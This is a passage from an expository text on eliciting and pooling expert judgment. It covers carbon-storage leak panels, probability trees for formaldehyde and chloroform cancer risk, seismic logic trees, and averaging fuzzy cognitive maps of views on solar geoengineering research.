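The right-hand column is fair to everyone, but it is so uninformative that no lay belief about climate sensitivity could conflict with it. It also depends heavily on step 1. When Ha-Duong merged the three experts who allowed for cooling with the four who allowed for very strong warming, the upper probability of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C fell from 0.61 to 0.15.

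Before combining the experts' views, Ha-Duong had replaced each expert's distribution with a vaguer belief that would lead to the same bets. With the original distributions, the method put the probability of a sensitivity below 1.5 °C between 0.79 and 1. Members of the larger schools disagreed in detail and cancelled each other out, so the lone dissenter's view dominated the result. Ha-Duong concludes that the method suits experts who state their beliefs loosely in the first place, and would rather define the schools from interviews and co-authorship records than from the experts' answers.

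An ordinary average can also be too wide. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) takes up Ha-Duong's climate example and proves that this happens if each expert's distribution has the right width. It suggests narrowing the average by a fixed factor, but acknowledges that the plain average can be useful when the experts are overconfident, as they usually are. Readers therefore can't judge how little the experts know from the width of a pooled range alone.

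### Eleven specialists and three sizes of leak

Carbon storage is a good test of explicit ranges because the risks are small, the periods are long and few sites exist. Operators capture carbon dioxide at a power station or factory, compress it into a dense fluid and pump it deep underground. It usually goes into a saline aquifer, a porous rock full of salt water, beneath a caprock that fluids can hardly penetrate.

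*Uncertainty in risk issues for carbon capture and geological storage* (Larkin, Gracie and colleagues, 2019) describes a panel of twelve specialists who met by video link in March 2015. They worked in universities and government research centres in North America, Europe, Australia and Saudi Arabia, and their fields included fluid mechanics, geophysics and the integrity of wells. One withdrew after the first day, saying they didn't know the subject well enough, which left eleven.

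The panel first agreed on definitions. A minor leak is light and slow but escapes the store. A major leak requires somebody to intervene, and a catastrophic one causes an evacuation or significant damage to infrastructure. The experts then privately gave a median and a 90 per cent range for each likelihood. The team weighted the experts using Cooke's classical model, with 18 technical test questions, two of which it later dropped.

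At a third meeting the experts reviewed the early results and agreed that several questions had been unclear. The team sent out an explanation, and each expert answered those questions again alone. The team discarded all the answers about earthquakes because some experts clearly lacked the basics of seismology, and excluding them would have left too few.

These are the weighted medians for leakage from storage, with the 90 per cent ranges in brackets:

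| Leak | Years 0 to 50 | Years 51 to 499 | Year 500 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 13 (1 in 1,520 to 1 in 1.4) | 1 in 9.9 (1 in 2,070 to 1 in 2) | 1 in 27 (1 in 8,340 to 1 in 2) |
| Major | 1 in 1,030 (1 in 96,400 to 1 in 35) | 1 in 890 (1 in 16,100 to 1 in 57) | 1 in 1,200 (1 in 172,000 to 1 in 100) |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 10,300 (1 in 1 million to 1 in 83) | 1 in 11,300 (1 in 1 million to 1 in 595) | 1 in 12,500 (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,020) |

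In their abstract, Larkin and colleagues round these to more than 1 in 30, about 1 in 1,000 and about 1 in 10,000, and call the likelihoods almost equal across the three periods. The 1 in 30 figure is a lower bound, since two of the three medians for a minor leak are more than twice as high.

The medians for the two periods are "almost equal", but the second period is nine times as long as the first, so they imply that the annual risk falls by a factor of seven to ten. The pessimistic limit for a catastrophic leak also drops, from 1 in 83 in the first 50 years to 1 in 1,020 after year 500.

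Earlier research had led people to expect a decline. Over time, carbon dioxide lodges in the pores of the rock, dissolves in the salt water and eventually turns into minerals. But it also keeps spreading for a while after injection stops, and the more caprock it touches, the more likely it is to reach a gap.

### What the leakage ranges mix together

Each bracket in the table combines the individual experts' uncertainty with the spread between experts, which was considerable. Larkin and colleagues report "two schools of thought", one giving much higher likelihoods than the other, especially for minor leaks. The pooled median may therefore fall between the two groups' estimates and represent neither group's view.

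Some of this disagreement may be about what "minor leak" means. The panel's definition contains no quantity, so the experts could think of leakage as a share of the injection rate, a share of everything stored or a number of tonnes a year. An expert who counts any detectable seepage will give a higher likelihood than one who pictures a measurable loss. The team suspects that its second round of questions did not remove all the ambiguity, and thinks another joint meeting might have helped.

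A 90 per cent range for a probability is also puzzling, but it makes sense if the expert is estimating the share of sites that will leak. The chance of a leak at one randomly chosen site is then the average of the shares the panel considered possible, weighted by their probabilities, rather than the median. The panel gave a 5 per cent probability to a share of at least 1 in 83 for catastrophic leaks in the first 50 years. That possibility alone contributes at least 0.05 × 1/83, or about 1 in 1,660, which is about six times the published median of 1 in 10,300. A leaflet that quoted only the median would understate the risk implied by the panel's answers.

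The medians are also not entirely consistent. The experts separately judged the likelihood of a major leak that measurably harms health or the environment, and their medians for the three periods were 1 in 1,030, 1 in 1,050 and 1 in 1,140. The last is slightly higher than their figure for major leaks of any sort in the same period, which is impossible, because harmful major leaks are only some of the major leaks. The gap is tiny, and the team warns against treating the figures as exact.

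A US Department of Energy estimate offers a rough check on the panel's answers about how much carbon dioxide the world's saline aquifers could hold. The panel's median was 28 billion tonnes, and its range was 0.1 to 76,000 billion. The department's low estimate for the United States alone was 2,379 billion tonnes, 85 times the panel's median for the whole world. Some experts may have estimated how much storage is practical rather than how much would physically fit. Either way, the panel's range included the department's figure but the median was far below it, which is a reason to publish the range.

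### How long to monitor a site

Larkin, Gracie and colleagues (2019), in the companion paper *Risk management in carbon capture and geological storage*, asked the same panel how long a store should be monitored. The median was 92 years and the 90 per cent range was 8 to 990 years. The abstract describes this range as three orders of magnitude, but it is roughly two, since 990 is about 124 times 8. The abstract also calls the upper value of almost 1,000 years the 5th percentile, although the method section defines the upper limit of every range as the 95th.

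The word "should" raises a more serious difficulty. Two experts could agree on every leakage figure and still answer 8 and 990, because one thinks operators shouldn't have to pay for remote possibilities and the other thinks we owe it to our descendants to keep watch. Their disagreement is about values, so the range doesn't show uncertainty about any fact, and test questions about geology can't establish whose answer deserves more weight.

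The same applies when the panel was asked what likelihood of leakage regulators should allow. The median answers were stricter than the panel's own estimates of what would happen:

| Leak | Likelihood regulators should allow | Estimated likelihood, years 0 to 50 | Estimate exceeds limit by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 202 | 1 in 13 | 16 |
| Major | 1 in 4,060 | 1 in 1,030 | 4 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 399,000 | 1 in 10,300 | 39 |

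Going by the medians, a typical site would fail the panel's own proposed standards. But the ranges for the limits and for the estimates overlap widely, so this doesn't show that the experts oppose carbon storage. Larkin and colleagues suspect that the members had not thought much about such limits before. Still, a resident who considers a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic leak unacceptable agrees with the panel's median, so a survey should not score her as misinformed.

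### Retention and the record so far

The panel's figures for quantities of gas are more reassuring than its figures for events. According to the companion paper, the experts expected a typical saline aquifer project to keep 99.8 per cent of its carbon dioxide for 1,000 years, with a range of 87 to 100 per cent. For carbon dioxide that oil companies pump into old fields to force out more oil, the median was much the same, but the lower limit was 54 per cent.

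The IPCC's 2005 special report suggested that stores would keep more than 99 per cent of their carbon dioxide over 1,000 years, and two research and oil-field projects, at Otway in Australia and Weyburn-Midale in Canada, adopted 99 per cent as their target. The panel's median comfortably meets that target, but its lower limit implies a 5 per cent chance of losing at least 13 per cent. However, the experts had agreed to count carbon dioxide as retained only if it stayed in the storage formation close to the injection wells, so some of the "lost" gas might simply have moved to other rock.

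There is still too little operating experience to decide between the two schools. A 2015 review by Jones and others, which Larkin and colleagues cite, found no direct evidence of significant leakage from existing stores, but this only weakly supports the lower likelihoods because there are so few sites. By 2018, two large saline projects had run for about ten years and two more for about three, or some 26 site-years in total. The probability of a clean record over that time was 96 per cent at the panel's median for minor leaks, and still about one half at the pessimistic limit of 1 in 1.4 over 50 years. The clean record therefore favours the median over the pessimistic limit by less than two to one.

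In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency cited the agricultural company ADM because fluid had moved out of the permitted zone through a monitoring well at its carbon storage site in Decatur, Illinois. This would probably count as a minor leak by the panel's definitions. One such event among so few sites is weak evidence for the higher likelihoods, and it has little bearing on major or catastrophic leaks.

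### Whether so wide a range can inform a decision

Whether the range matters depends on the decision. Larkin and colleagues quote estimates that carbon storage would need up to 3,000 large sites, holding 123 billion tonnes, to play its expected part in cutting emissions by 2050. If every site lost 13 per cent over 1,000 years, 16 billion tonnes would leak, about half of what the world emitted from fossil fuels and industry in 2010. Someone deciding whether leakage defeats the purpose of storage can answer no at either end of the range.

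For local safety, the two ends lead to very different plans. Applying the panel's limits for the first 50 years to 3,000 sites gives these expected numbers of sites with a leak:

| Leak | Optimistic limit | Median | Pessimistic limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 | 230 | 2,100 |
| Major | 0.03 | 3 | 86 |
| Catastrophic | 0.003 | 0.3 | 36 |

A government that expected no catastrophic leaks might leave emergencies to the operators, while one that expected 36 would want evacuation plans, insurance and a fund for victims. A government can't tell from the range how many to expect, but the range shows that better information about catastrophic leaks would be worth paying for. Better information about total losses would hardly affect the case for storage.

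A leak can be catastrophic by the panel's definition without killing anyone. Roberts and others estimated that the annual risk of dying from natural carbon dioxide seeps in Italy is about 1 in 100 million, and they expected engineered stores to be safer. If a reference model listed only the panel's figure for "catastrophic" leaks, lay readers might imagine something worse than the experts meant.

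### A typical site and an actual one

The panel knew it was judging a generic site, properly chosen and designed, and Larkin and colleagues warn against using the results to assess a particular project. The warning matters because the main hazards vary so much from place to place. When the experts rated 29 hazards for likelihood and severity, only old wells that nobody knows about or can find scored as a high risk. Known but abandoned wells ranked third. A region that has produced oil for a century may have hundreds of both kinds, while another region may have none.

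Suppose nine sites in ten have no old wells and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major leak, while the tenth has old wells and a 1 in 100 chance. The average is about 1 in 920, close to the panel's median, but it overstates the risk about elevenfold at sites without old wells and understates it about ninefold at sites with them. The experts could know both probabilities exactly, in which case the range would describe differences between sites, and surveying the site would remove most of it.

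Models of individual sites can give figures far from the generic ones. The assessment for FutureGen, a planned American project, put the probability of an eruptive release below one in a million over 5,000 years. Per year, that is about 10,000 times lower than the panel's median for a catastrophic leak in the first 50 years. The two events are not quite the same, and a developer's assessment may be optimistic. Shell, for example, estimated that its Quest store in Alberta would not leak at all. But we would also expect a gap as large as FutureGen's if a few bad sites account for most of the generic risk.

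Experts studying a site may change their opinions without good reason. Polson and others followed experts through an assessment of two model storage sites in Scotland. The experts considered most of the risks low from the start, and new information reduced the uncertainty, but they also changed their minds about some risks without new information.

A survey of the general public can reasonably use a typical site, with the panel's range as the baseline and the two schools shown separately. For people who live beside a proposed storage site, the baseline has to be specific to that site. If there are forgotten wells under the town, a resident who puts the chance of a major leak far above 1 in 1,000 may know about a risk that the panel was told to leave out.

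## Putting probabilities on rival causal models

Ranges and pooled figures are useful when experts give different values for the same quantity. If the experts instead have different theories of how a harm comes about, a researcher can draw the theories as branches of one tree and ask each expert how probable each branch is. Experts who favour one theory can still give some probability to the others. Calculating the result for each branch shows how much the choice of theory matters.

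Cancer risk assessors developed such trees because they have to extrapolate from high doses to much lower ones. In an industry experiment on formaldehyde, a gas that some glues and insulation release, 103 of 232 rats that breathed 14.3 parts per million (ppm) developed nasal cancer. At 5.6 ppm, two of 235 did, and at 2 ppm, none of 236 did. People usually breathe far less than that, so any estimate of their risk depends on a theory of what happens at low doses.

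### Eight experts and three branches

Hawkins and Graham (1988), in *Expert Scientific Judgment and Cancer Risk Assessment*, examined one disputed step in assessing formaldehyde's cancer risk. Regulators assumed that the amount of formaldehyde reaching the DNA in the nose is proportional to the amount in the air. Toxicologists at an industry institute had exposed rats to radioactively labelled formaldehyde and reported that proportionately less of it reached the DNA at low concentrations. The EPA convened a panel to decide whether these data were good enough to use, and the panel called them premature.

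Hawkins and Graham thought a yes-or-no question had left the panel little choice. They interviewed eight specialists nominated by other researchers and asked each to assign probabilities to three possible relationships between the chemical's concentration and the amount that reaches the DNA: roughly linear (the regulators' assumption), sublinear (the institute's) and supralinear, in which proportionately more reaches the DNA at low concentrations.

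Two of the institute's scientists, Starr and Buck, had calculated the lifetime chance of a malignant tumour from long-term exposure to 0.1 ppm. It was 25 in 100 million on the linear assumption and 0.47 in 100 million using the new rat data. Suppose that a supralinear relationship would make it 250. Expert B's average risk is then 0.05 × 250 + 0.80 × 25 + 0.15 × 0.47, or about 33 in 100 million. The probabilities below are the experts' own:

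| Expert | Supralinear (risk 250) | Roughly linear (risk 25) | Sublinear (risk 0.47) | Average risk per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 33 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 92 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 38 |
| G | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.9 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The averages are only an illustration, because the experts were judging rats, and five of the eight doubted that a two-day experiment could represent long exposure. But they show how little you can learn about an expert's views from an average. B and D have similar averages, though B is fairly convinced of the linear theory and D is undecided. C is not especially worried about formaldehyde but has the highest average, because C did not trust the measurements and spread the probability evenly, which put a third of it on the most dangerous branch.

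The separate probabilities are more useful for a reference model. A lay person may assume that a tenth of the exposure means a tenth of the dose, which B considers 80 per cent likely and H considers impossible.

Hawkins and Graham also asked what probabilities the experts would have given without the new data. This was a little artificial, since the data were already published, but it helped show where the experts disagreed. The new data raised Expert E's probability for the sublinear theory from 0.33 to 0.95. B, C and F did not change their probabilities, because they doubted that the experiment measured what it was meant to. Hawkins and Graham expected direct chemical evidence to bring the experts much closer to agreement. They advised regulators to report two risk estimates until then, one linear and one sublinear.

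### Six questions about formaldehyde

John Evans, Robert Sielken and colleagues extended the idea to the whole chain from air to tumour. Morgan, who generally prefers not to combine experts, singles out their trees as a way to handle uncertainty about how the science works. Small (2008), in *Methods for Assessing Uncertainty in Fundamental Assumptions and Associated Models*, rebuilds their formaldehyde tree using probabilities that Holland and Sielken had assigned around 1990. It asks six questions:

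1. Does formaldehyde cause cancer in people? Yes has a probability of 0.8.
2. How does it do so? The options are by making cells multiply (0.8), by damaging genes (0.005) or both (0.195).
3. Which measure of dose matters? It could be the concentration in the air (0.1), the total daily intake (0.3) or the amount bound to DNA in the airways (0.6).
4. How does risk rise with dose? There are four curves, from one that is almost flat at low doses, as if there were a threshold, to a straight line.
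5. Which rat tumours count? Either the malignant ones alone (0.8) or the benign ones as well (0.2).
6. How does a rat's dose translate into a person's? Analysts can treat the two as equivalent or scale by body weight in either of two ways.

The options combine to give 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 432 ends. At each end, the analyst fits the chosen curve to the chosen tumours and calculates a risk. The probability of an end is the product of the probabilities of the options leading to it. At one end, for example, formaldehyde causes cancer in people (0.8) by making cells multiply (0.8), the dose bound to DNA matters (0.6), the threshold-like curve applies (0.2), only malignant tumours count (0.8), and rats and people are equivalent (0.8). The product is 0.049, so this end has a probability of about 5 per cent.

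The probabilities for the fourth question depend on the answers to the second and third. The straight line gets 0.75 if formaldehyde acts only by damaging genes and the dose bound to DNA matters, but zero if formaldehyde acts only by making cells multiply. A third of the 432 ends have a probability of zero for reasons like this. An analyst who used the same probabilities for the curves regardless of the earlier answers would give weight to combinations that make no biological sense.

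Small reports the results for someone who breathes one part per billion for 30 hours a week from the age of four:

| Estimate used at each end | Probability of zero risk | Probability of a risk above 1 in a million | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting curve | 83.1% | 6.6% | 2.1 in a million |
| Upper 95 per cent confidence limit | 40.5% | about 21% | 3.9 in a million |

"Zero" here includes anything below one in a trillion. The average in the first row is over 1 in a million, although the tree gives only a 6.6 per cent chance that the risk is that high. Nearly all of the average comes from a few endpoints with high risks but small probabilities.

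The 40.5 per cent is the sum of two probabilities in the tree. The probability that formaldehyde does not cause cancer in people is 0.2. The probability that it does, but follows the threshold-like curve, is 0.8 × 0.256, or 0.205. So on the cautious calculation, all the reassurance seems to come from those two claims.

The probability assigned to the first question has little effect on the result. In 2004 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen, so an analyst would now set that probability close to 1. If everything else stayed the same, the probability of zero risk in the first row would fall only from 83 to 79 per cent. The experts disagree mainly about what happens at very low doses.

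### Experts who agreed on the tree but not the weights

Holland and Sielken's probabilities form a single set, so they don't show how far experts differ. Evans and colleagues examined those differences for chloroform, which forms when waterworks chlorinate drinking water (*Use of Probabilistic Expert Judgment in Uncertainty Analysis of Carcinogenic Potency*, 1994). A panel of science-policy specialists chose experts in cancer biology, in how the body processes chemicals and in dose-response modelling. At a workshop, the experts reviewed the data, practised giving probabilities and agreed on a probability tree. Each expert then assigned their own probabilities to its branches.

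Although the experts agreed on the tree, their results differed considerably. For water with 100 parts per billion of chloroform, some experts' distributions implied essentially no risk, while others gave at least some probability to risks that regulators would usually act on. Estimates based on liver tumours in animals were also much lower than those based on kidney tumours. Sharing a tree did let the team discuss which scientific questions lay behind the different answers.

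New evidence may not bring such experts together quickly. Small considers a study of how formaldehyde causes cancer that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time and each of the two wrong answers 10 per cent of the time. If the study reported gene damage alone, Holland and Sielken's probability for that answer would rise from 0.005 to only 0.04, while a starting probability of 0.2 would rise to 0.67. An expert who started at zero, as H did for two of the three branches in the earlier study, would stay at zero whatever the evidence.

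### Logic trees for earthquakes

Seismologists call the same device a logic tree, and nuclear regulators have built a formal procedure around it. Designers of a nuclear plant need to know the yearly probability that shaking at the site will exceed a given strength. Experts disagree about where earthquakes can start, how large they can get and how quickly the shaking weakens with distance. Each path through the tree combines one answer to each of these questions and gives a complete set of probabilities.

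Suppose three paths give yearly chances of damaging shaking of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The weighted average is about 1 in 3,800, and three-quarters of it comes from the first path, so one pessimistic expert can dominate the result.

In 1997 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published guidelines by the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, whose initials, SSHAC, became the name of the procedure. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) is the current version. In 2021, Commission staff took part in a SSHAC study of how the ground beneath a site alters earthquake shaking.

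Experts in this procedure must represent more than their own opinions. Under the original guidelines, they had to give the distribution that the informed technical community as a whole would give. Later versions require the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the central view, the spread of the main body of views, and the outer limits of defensible views. Proponents argue for particular models at workshops. Evaluators then have to set aside any model of their own and weigh all the proposals, and a review panel checks that they have considered the full range and justified the weights.

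A weight in a SSHAC tree is therefore a judgement about the state of a field, whereas a weight in the chloroform tree was one person's belief. A single SSHAC tree could serve as a common baseline, but readers could not tell from it which experts disagreed with each other.

Seismologists can also check some of their weights against data. When analysts updated the shaking models for central and eastern North America in 2013, they grouped similar equations into clusters. They weighted the clusters, and the equations within each cluster, partly by how well they matched recorded earthquakes. However, large earthquakes are rare there, so the analysts had little data on the shaking that matters most.

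### Branches that overlap and branches that are missing

Probabilities can add up to 1 only if the branches exclude one another. The formaldehyde tree meets this condition for its second question by including "both" as a separate answer. Near-duplicates are harder to spot. An analyst with no reason to prefer any of three models might give each a third, and the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) accepts equal weights in such cases. If somebody then splits the first model into two slightly different versions, equal weights become a quarter each, and the two versions together get a half instead of the original third, without any new evidence. Weighting clusters of similar models before weighting the models within them, as the seismologists did, prevents this.

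Small warns that a tree's results hold only if its branches cover all the possibilities, at least roughly, and adds that the formaldehyde tree leaves out some processes that scientists consider important. One can add a branch for "something else", but there is no model from which to calculate its risk. If an expert gave that branch 10 per cent, the 83.1 per cent probability of zero risk would become a range from 74.8 to 84.8 per cent. The average risk would be far less certain, because a missing theory that implied a risk of 1 in 1,000 would add 100 in a million to an average of about 2 in a million.

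Omissions from models can do serious harm. Burgman and colleagues describe how British modellers advised the government during the COVID-19 pandemic using models that left out agency staff, who worked in several care homes and could carry the virus between them. More than 20,000 people died in care homes. Ian Hall, one of the modellers, said later that plenty of academics and policy-makers could have told them about these connections if asked. Changing the weights on the existing models would not have revealed the omission.

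### How people come to draw different models

Burgman and colleagues argue that the biases that distort experts' numbers probably distort their diagrams too. An expert may draw the causes that come to mind most easily, or keep to a familiar type of model and look for evidence that fits it. In a group, high-status members can get their assumptions adopted while dissenters keep quiet. But researchers have studied these effects much less for diagrams than for numbers, and Burgman and colleagues call their influence on model structure a largely open question.

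An expert's diagram also depends on how the analyst elicits it. People who draw freehand produce fairly small diagrams. The diagrams have many more arrows if the analyst instead asks, for every pair of factors, whether one affects the other. Two panels could therefore appear to disagree about structure only because their interviewers used different methods. Asking about every pair also quickly becomes more work as factors are added, since 20 factors make 190 pairs.

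Merging the diagrams afterwards also makes the result hard to test. In the consensus diagram from the Australian fire workshop, arrows connect every pair of themes except climate and fire, so the diagram rules out very little and evidence can hardly count against it. Separate branches keep each group's claims specific enough to test.

Burgman and colleagues favour having people work independently before they talk. Shea and others proposed that each group build its own model, discuss the differences with the other groups in a structured meeting, and then revise its model alone. Nicholson and others designed a system in which anonymous participants draw their own diagrams, then agree on a common set of factors and arrows, and only then supply probabilities. Shea's scheme leaves several models that could become branches, while Nicholson's is meant to produce one structure, which is less useful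 if the disagreement is real.

Every expert also has to agree to the tree. The chloroform experts built theirs together, so none of them could easily complain that it left out a favoured theory. If an analyst draws the tree alone, an expert who rejects how it divides the question can only refuse to answer or give weights to options they consider badly posed.

### What a weight on a model means

Burgman and colleagues quote the statistician George Box's remark that essentially all models are wrong. If so, the probability that any one model is exactly true is close to zero, and weights that add up to 1 must mean something else. Each weight could be the probability that its model is the closest to the truth of those listed, but not the probability that the model is good enough to use, because two models might both be good enough and the weights could then add up to more than 1.

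Even a question about which model is "closest to the truth" needs to specify the dose. Small points out that different curves often fit the animal data about equally well but diverge enormously at the doses people receive. An expert asked for the best model may think of the fit at high doses, so it is safer to ask which model will come closest to the true risk at one part per billion.

The National Research Council doubts that anyone should average across models, even when the weights are sound. It imagines a chemical that gives tumours to 200 of 1,000 mice. Scientists think it equally likely that this result does or does not apply to humans. If it does, the chemical causes 2,000 deaths a year, and if not, it causes none. The average is 1,000 deaths, which is wrong under either theory. The council compares this to an official who has one forecast that a hurricane will hit New Orleans and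 another that it will hit Tampa, and who sends all the relief workers to Alabama because it lies halfway between.

The official's mistake is averaging the forecasts before considering the options. The weights are still useful for comparing how each plan would turn out under each forecast. The council therefore recommends showing every model with its own uncertainty range and weight. It would allow a single combined distribution for some purposes, such as setting research priorities.

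Analysts can also leave out the weights. The National Academies' *Uncertainty and Variability* suggests separate causal scenarios when it is too hard to give probabilities to different mathematical relationships. In each scenario, analysts assume one theory is true and work out the remaining uncertainty. But the same chapter criticises the EPA for publishing each expert's estimate on fine-particle pollution separately and without weights, because an official could not tell which values were more likely.

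Estimates of the cancer risk from the solvent benzene are an example of an unweighted tree. Small describes how Crump calculated the risk under 96 combinations of assumptions, and the highest result was almost 300 times the lowest. The EPA published a range with the same upper end but a lower end about 80 times higher. Neither range came with probabilities for the values inside it, so a reader who saw both could not tell how seriously to take the low estimates that the EPA had left out.

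## Keeping several diagrams side by side: solar geoengineering

An expert who rejects the branches of a weighted tree cannot honestly assign probabilities to them. In that case, a researcher can draw a complete diagram for each expert or camp and publish the diagrams side by side. Solar geoengineering suits this approach because its experts disagree even about whether anyone should study it.

Experts argue most about stratospheric aerosol injection, which would cool the planet by putting small reflecting particles into the upper atmosphere. Few people want to start soon. Supporters of research say that a government may one day try it anyway, and that ignorance would make the attempt more dangerous. Opponents say that research makes deployment more likely and weakens the effort to cut emissions. Both sides appeal to precaution and share many worries.

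In *Eliciting Mental Models for Understanding Reasoning for and Against Solar Geoengineering Research*, Rothman, Aminpour and colleagues (2023) drew a separate map of each expert's reasoning. They distinguished laboratory research (including computer simulations and social science) from small field trials, because some experts accept the first but not the second.

### From 59 papers to ten maps

The team began with a database search that produced 256 relevant publications, of which 59 argued at some length for or against research. From these 59 the team extracted 22 concepts, such as public concern about climate change and the legitimacy of solar geoengineering as a policy option, and 61 relationships between them. Three experts tried out a draft. At this stage the arrows had a direction but no sign or strength.

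The participants came from a pool of just over 250 scholars. Most had written about solar geoengineering, but the team also added people who had launched or been among the first to sign a call for an international agreement not to use it, so as not to miss opponents who had published nothing on the subject. Ten people completed both the questionnaire and an interview. Seven worked in universities, two in non-profit organisations and one in government.

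A typical question asked how more laboratory research would directly affect the level of emissions cuts. The seven answers ran from "strongly decrease" through "no effect" to "strongly increase", and participants could also say they didn't know. An analyst can turn these answers into numbers from −1 to +1, for example in steps of a third. The questionnaire has 46 questions of this kind and 15 open ones inviting participants to add factors, so the total of 61 relationships seems to count both.

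The team built a map from each person's answers and went through it with that person online. Participants could add or delete concepts and change any arrow. They had also answered separate questions about the overall effect of research on society, and the interviewers pointed out where a map implied a different answer.

### How a fuzzy cognitive map is computed

Each of the ten maps is a fuzzy cognitive map, a causal diagram whose arrows carry a sign and a strength. "Fuzzy" means that a cause can operate to a degree. Osoba and Kosko (2019), in *Beyond DAGs*, explain the calculation. The analyst gives every factor a starting value, usually between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present), and then updates all the factors at once, again and again. If eᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from factor i to factor j, the new value of factor j is

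Cⱼ = Φ(C₁e₁ⱼ + C₂e₂ⱼ + … + Cₙeₙⱼ),

where Φ is a function that keeps the result within bounds.

Osoba and Kosko illustrate this with five factors in the life of a dolphin pod: clustering, fatigue, rest, a threat such as a shark, and flight. Every arrow is +1 or −1, and a factor switches on if its inputs add up to more than zero. When a shark appears, it sends +1 to clustering and to flight and −1 to rest, so at the next step the dolphins cluster and flee. Those two factors send +2 to fatigue, and the dolphins tire. Fatigue leads to rest, the resting pod attracts a shark, and the cycle starts again. If the analyst holds the threat at 1, to represent a shark that keeps chasing the pod, the map settles into a different cycle.

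When a map has no loops, multiplying the strengths along each path and adding the products gives a good idea of the result. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of research both think that it improves understanding (0.5), that understanding lowers the risk to society (−0.6), and that research makes deployment more likely (0.4). They differ only over how much deployment raises the risk, which the supporter puts at 0.3 and the opponent at 0.9.

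| Path | Supporter | Opponent | Average of the two maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research → understanding → risk | 0.5 × −0.6 = −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Research → deployment → risk | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| Net effect of research on risk | −0.18 | +0.06 | −0.06 |

The two experts draw the same diagram and agree on three of its four strengths, but they reach opposite conclusions about research. In the averaged diagram, research slightly lowers the risk, and a reader can't see that one expert thinks research is harmful.

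In this example, the choice of bounding function changes the sizes of the effects but not their signs. With Φ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a common choice, raising research from 0 to 1 lowers the risk by 0.011 on the supporter's map, raises it by 0.004 on the opponent's and lowers it by 0.004 on the averaged one. These numbers are not probabilities and have no units. As Osoba and Kosko acknowledge, such maps give up numerical precision to show patterns, so a researcher can compare the directions and rough sizes of the effects but can't say how large the risk is.

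Loops make path multiplication less reliable. In the questionnaire for the ten experts, better understanding can improve the governance of research, governance can change the strength of the lobby for deployment, a stronger lobby can make deployment more likely, and deployment adds to understanding. If the strengths around that loop multiply to 0.2, an initial gain in understanding of 1 comes back as 0.2, then 0.04, and so on. Without a bounding function, the total gain is 1.25. Repeated updating includes these later gains automatically.

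### What goes wrong when maps are averaged

Researchers who use fuzzy cognitive maps often merge them. Osoba and Kosko recommend averaging the maps arrow by arrow, and one advantage is that the result is always another fuzzy cognitive map. The usual probability diagrams can't contain loops, so they are harder to merge. If one expert has an arrow from A to B and another has one from B to A, the combined diagram contains a loop.

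Averaging can hide a majority's view as well as a minority's. If four of ten experts held the supporters' map above and six held the opponents', the averaged strength of the arrow from deployment to risk would be 0.66. The net effect of research would be −0.036, so the averaged map would still show research lowering the risk, although most of the panel thinks it raises it. Opponents would have to make up more than three-quarters of the panel to change the sign, because in this example each supporter expects a benefit three times as large as the small harm each opponent expects.

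In the earlier pooling example, multiplying averages gave a harm of 6.25, although both experts said 4. On a map, the same error can reverse a unanimous conclusion. Suppose expert A thinks research makes deployment very much likelier (1.0) but deployment adds little risk (0.2), and expert B thinks the reverse (0.2 and 1.0). Multiplying the two arrows gives 0.20 for the path through deployment on both experts' maps. After adding the −0.30 from better understanding, both conclude that research lowers the risk by 0.10. The averaged map has 0.6 on each arrow and therefore 0.36 for the path, so research appears to raise the risk by 0.06.

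Averaging cancels arrows with opposite signs, as it would have cancelled the forest ecologists' opposite forecasts. Some opponents believe that research makes governments less concerned about cutting emissions, while some supporters believe that it shows how serious climate change is and so leads to larger cuts. Averaging −0.5 and +0.5 for that arrow gives zero, as if research had no effect on emissions. Osoba and Kosko mention a remedy in which every factor is given an opposite ("government stability" and "government instability"), so that all the strengths are positive and nothing cancels. This doubles the number of factors.

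A factor that an expert never mentioned also counts as zero in the average, as if the expert had said it doesn't matter. The expert may only have been thinking about another part of the problem.

*Ecosystems in the Mind* describes how Özesmi collected 31 maps of a wetland in Turkey from villagers, holiday-home owners, conservation groups and officials in the summers of 1997 and 1998, and added them together with equal weights. People who know different parts of an ecosystem can give a better picture together than alone, much as the geologist and the epidemiologist did for radon. But Özesmi quotes the management researcher Colin Eden's warning that a team map made in this way "does not belong to anyone".

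Osoba and Kosko point out that if the experts are roughly a random sample, the averaged map approaches the population's average map as the sample grows. This statistical argument for averaging does not apply to a panel recruited to include every school of thought, because such a panel is not a random sample. Even a perfect estimate of the population's average map would have the faults described above if the population were divided.

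The choice of weights can matter as much as the maps. *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Adigun, Panda and Kosko, 2026) proposes giving more weight on each question to experts whose conclusions differ from the group's, on the grounds that a dissenting answer is more informative. They tested the idea on seven artificial experts, made by randomly deleting and reversing arrows in a 13-factor map of stroke risk and adding a little noise. With one set of weights, switching on "age" in the combined map led to no risk of stroke, but when they reweighted the same seven maps by their own method, the risk never went away.

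The second answer is obviously better medically. But this is weak evidence for the method, because the artificial experts differed only by chance, and a dissenter had no special knowledge to contribute. The more important result for anyone building a reference model is that two defensible sets of weights gave opposite answers to a simple question.

Experts find it easier to give only the sign of each arrow. Osoba and Kosko report that experts are far more likely to agree on signs than on signs and strengths together, and that the same expert may give different strengths on different days. But a researcher who leaves out the strengths to get more reliable data may hide the disagreement entirely. The supporter and the opponent in the worked example agree on every sign, so without strengths their maps would be identical, each with one path that raises the risk and one that lowers it.

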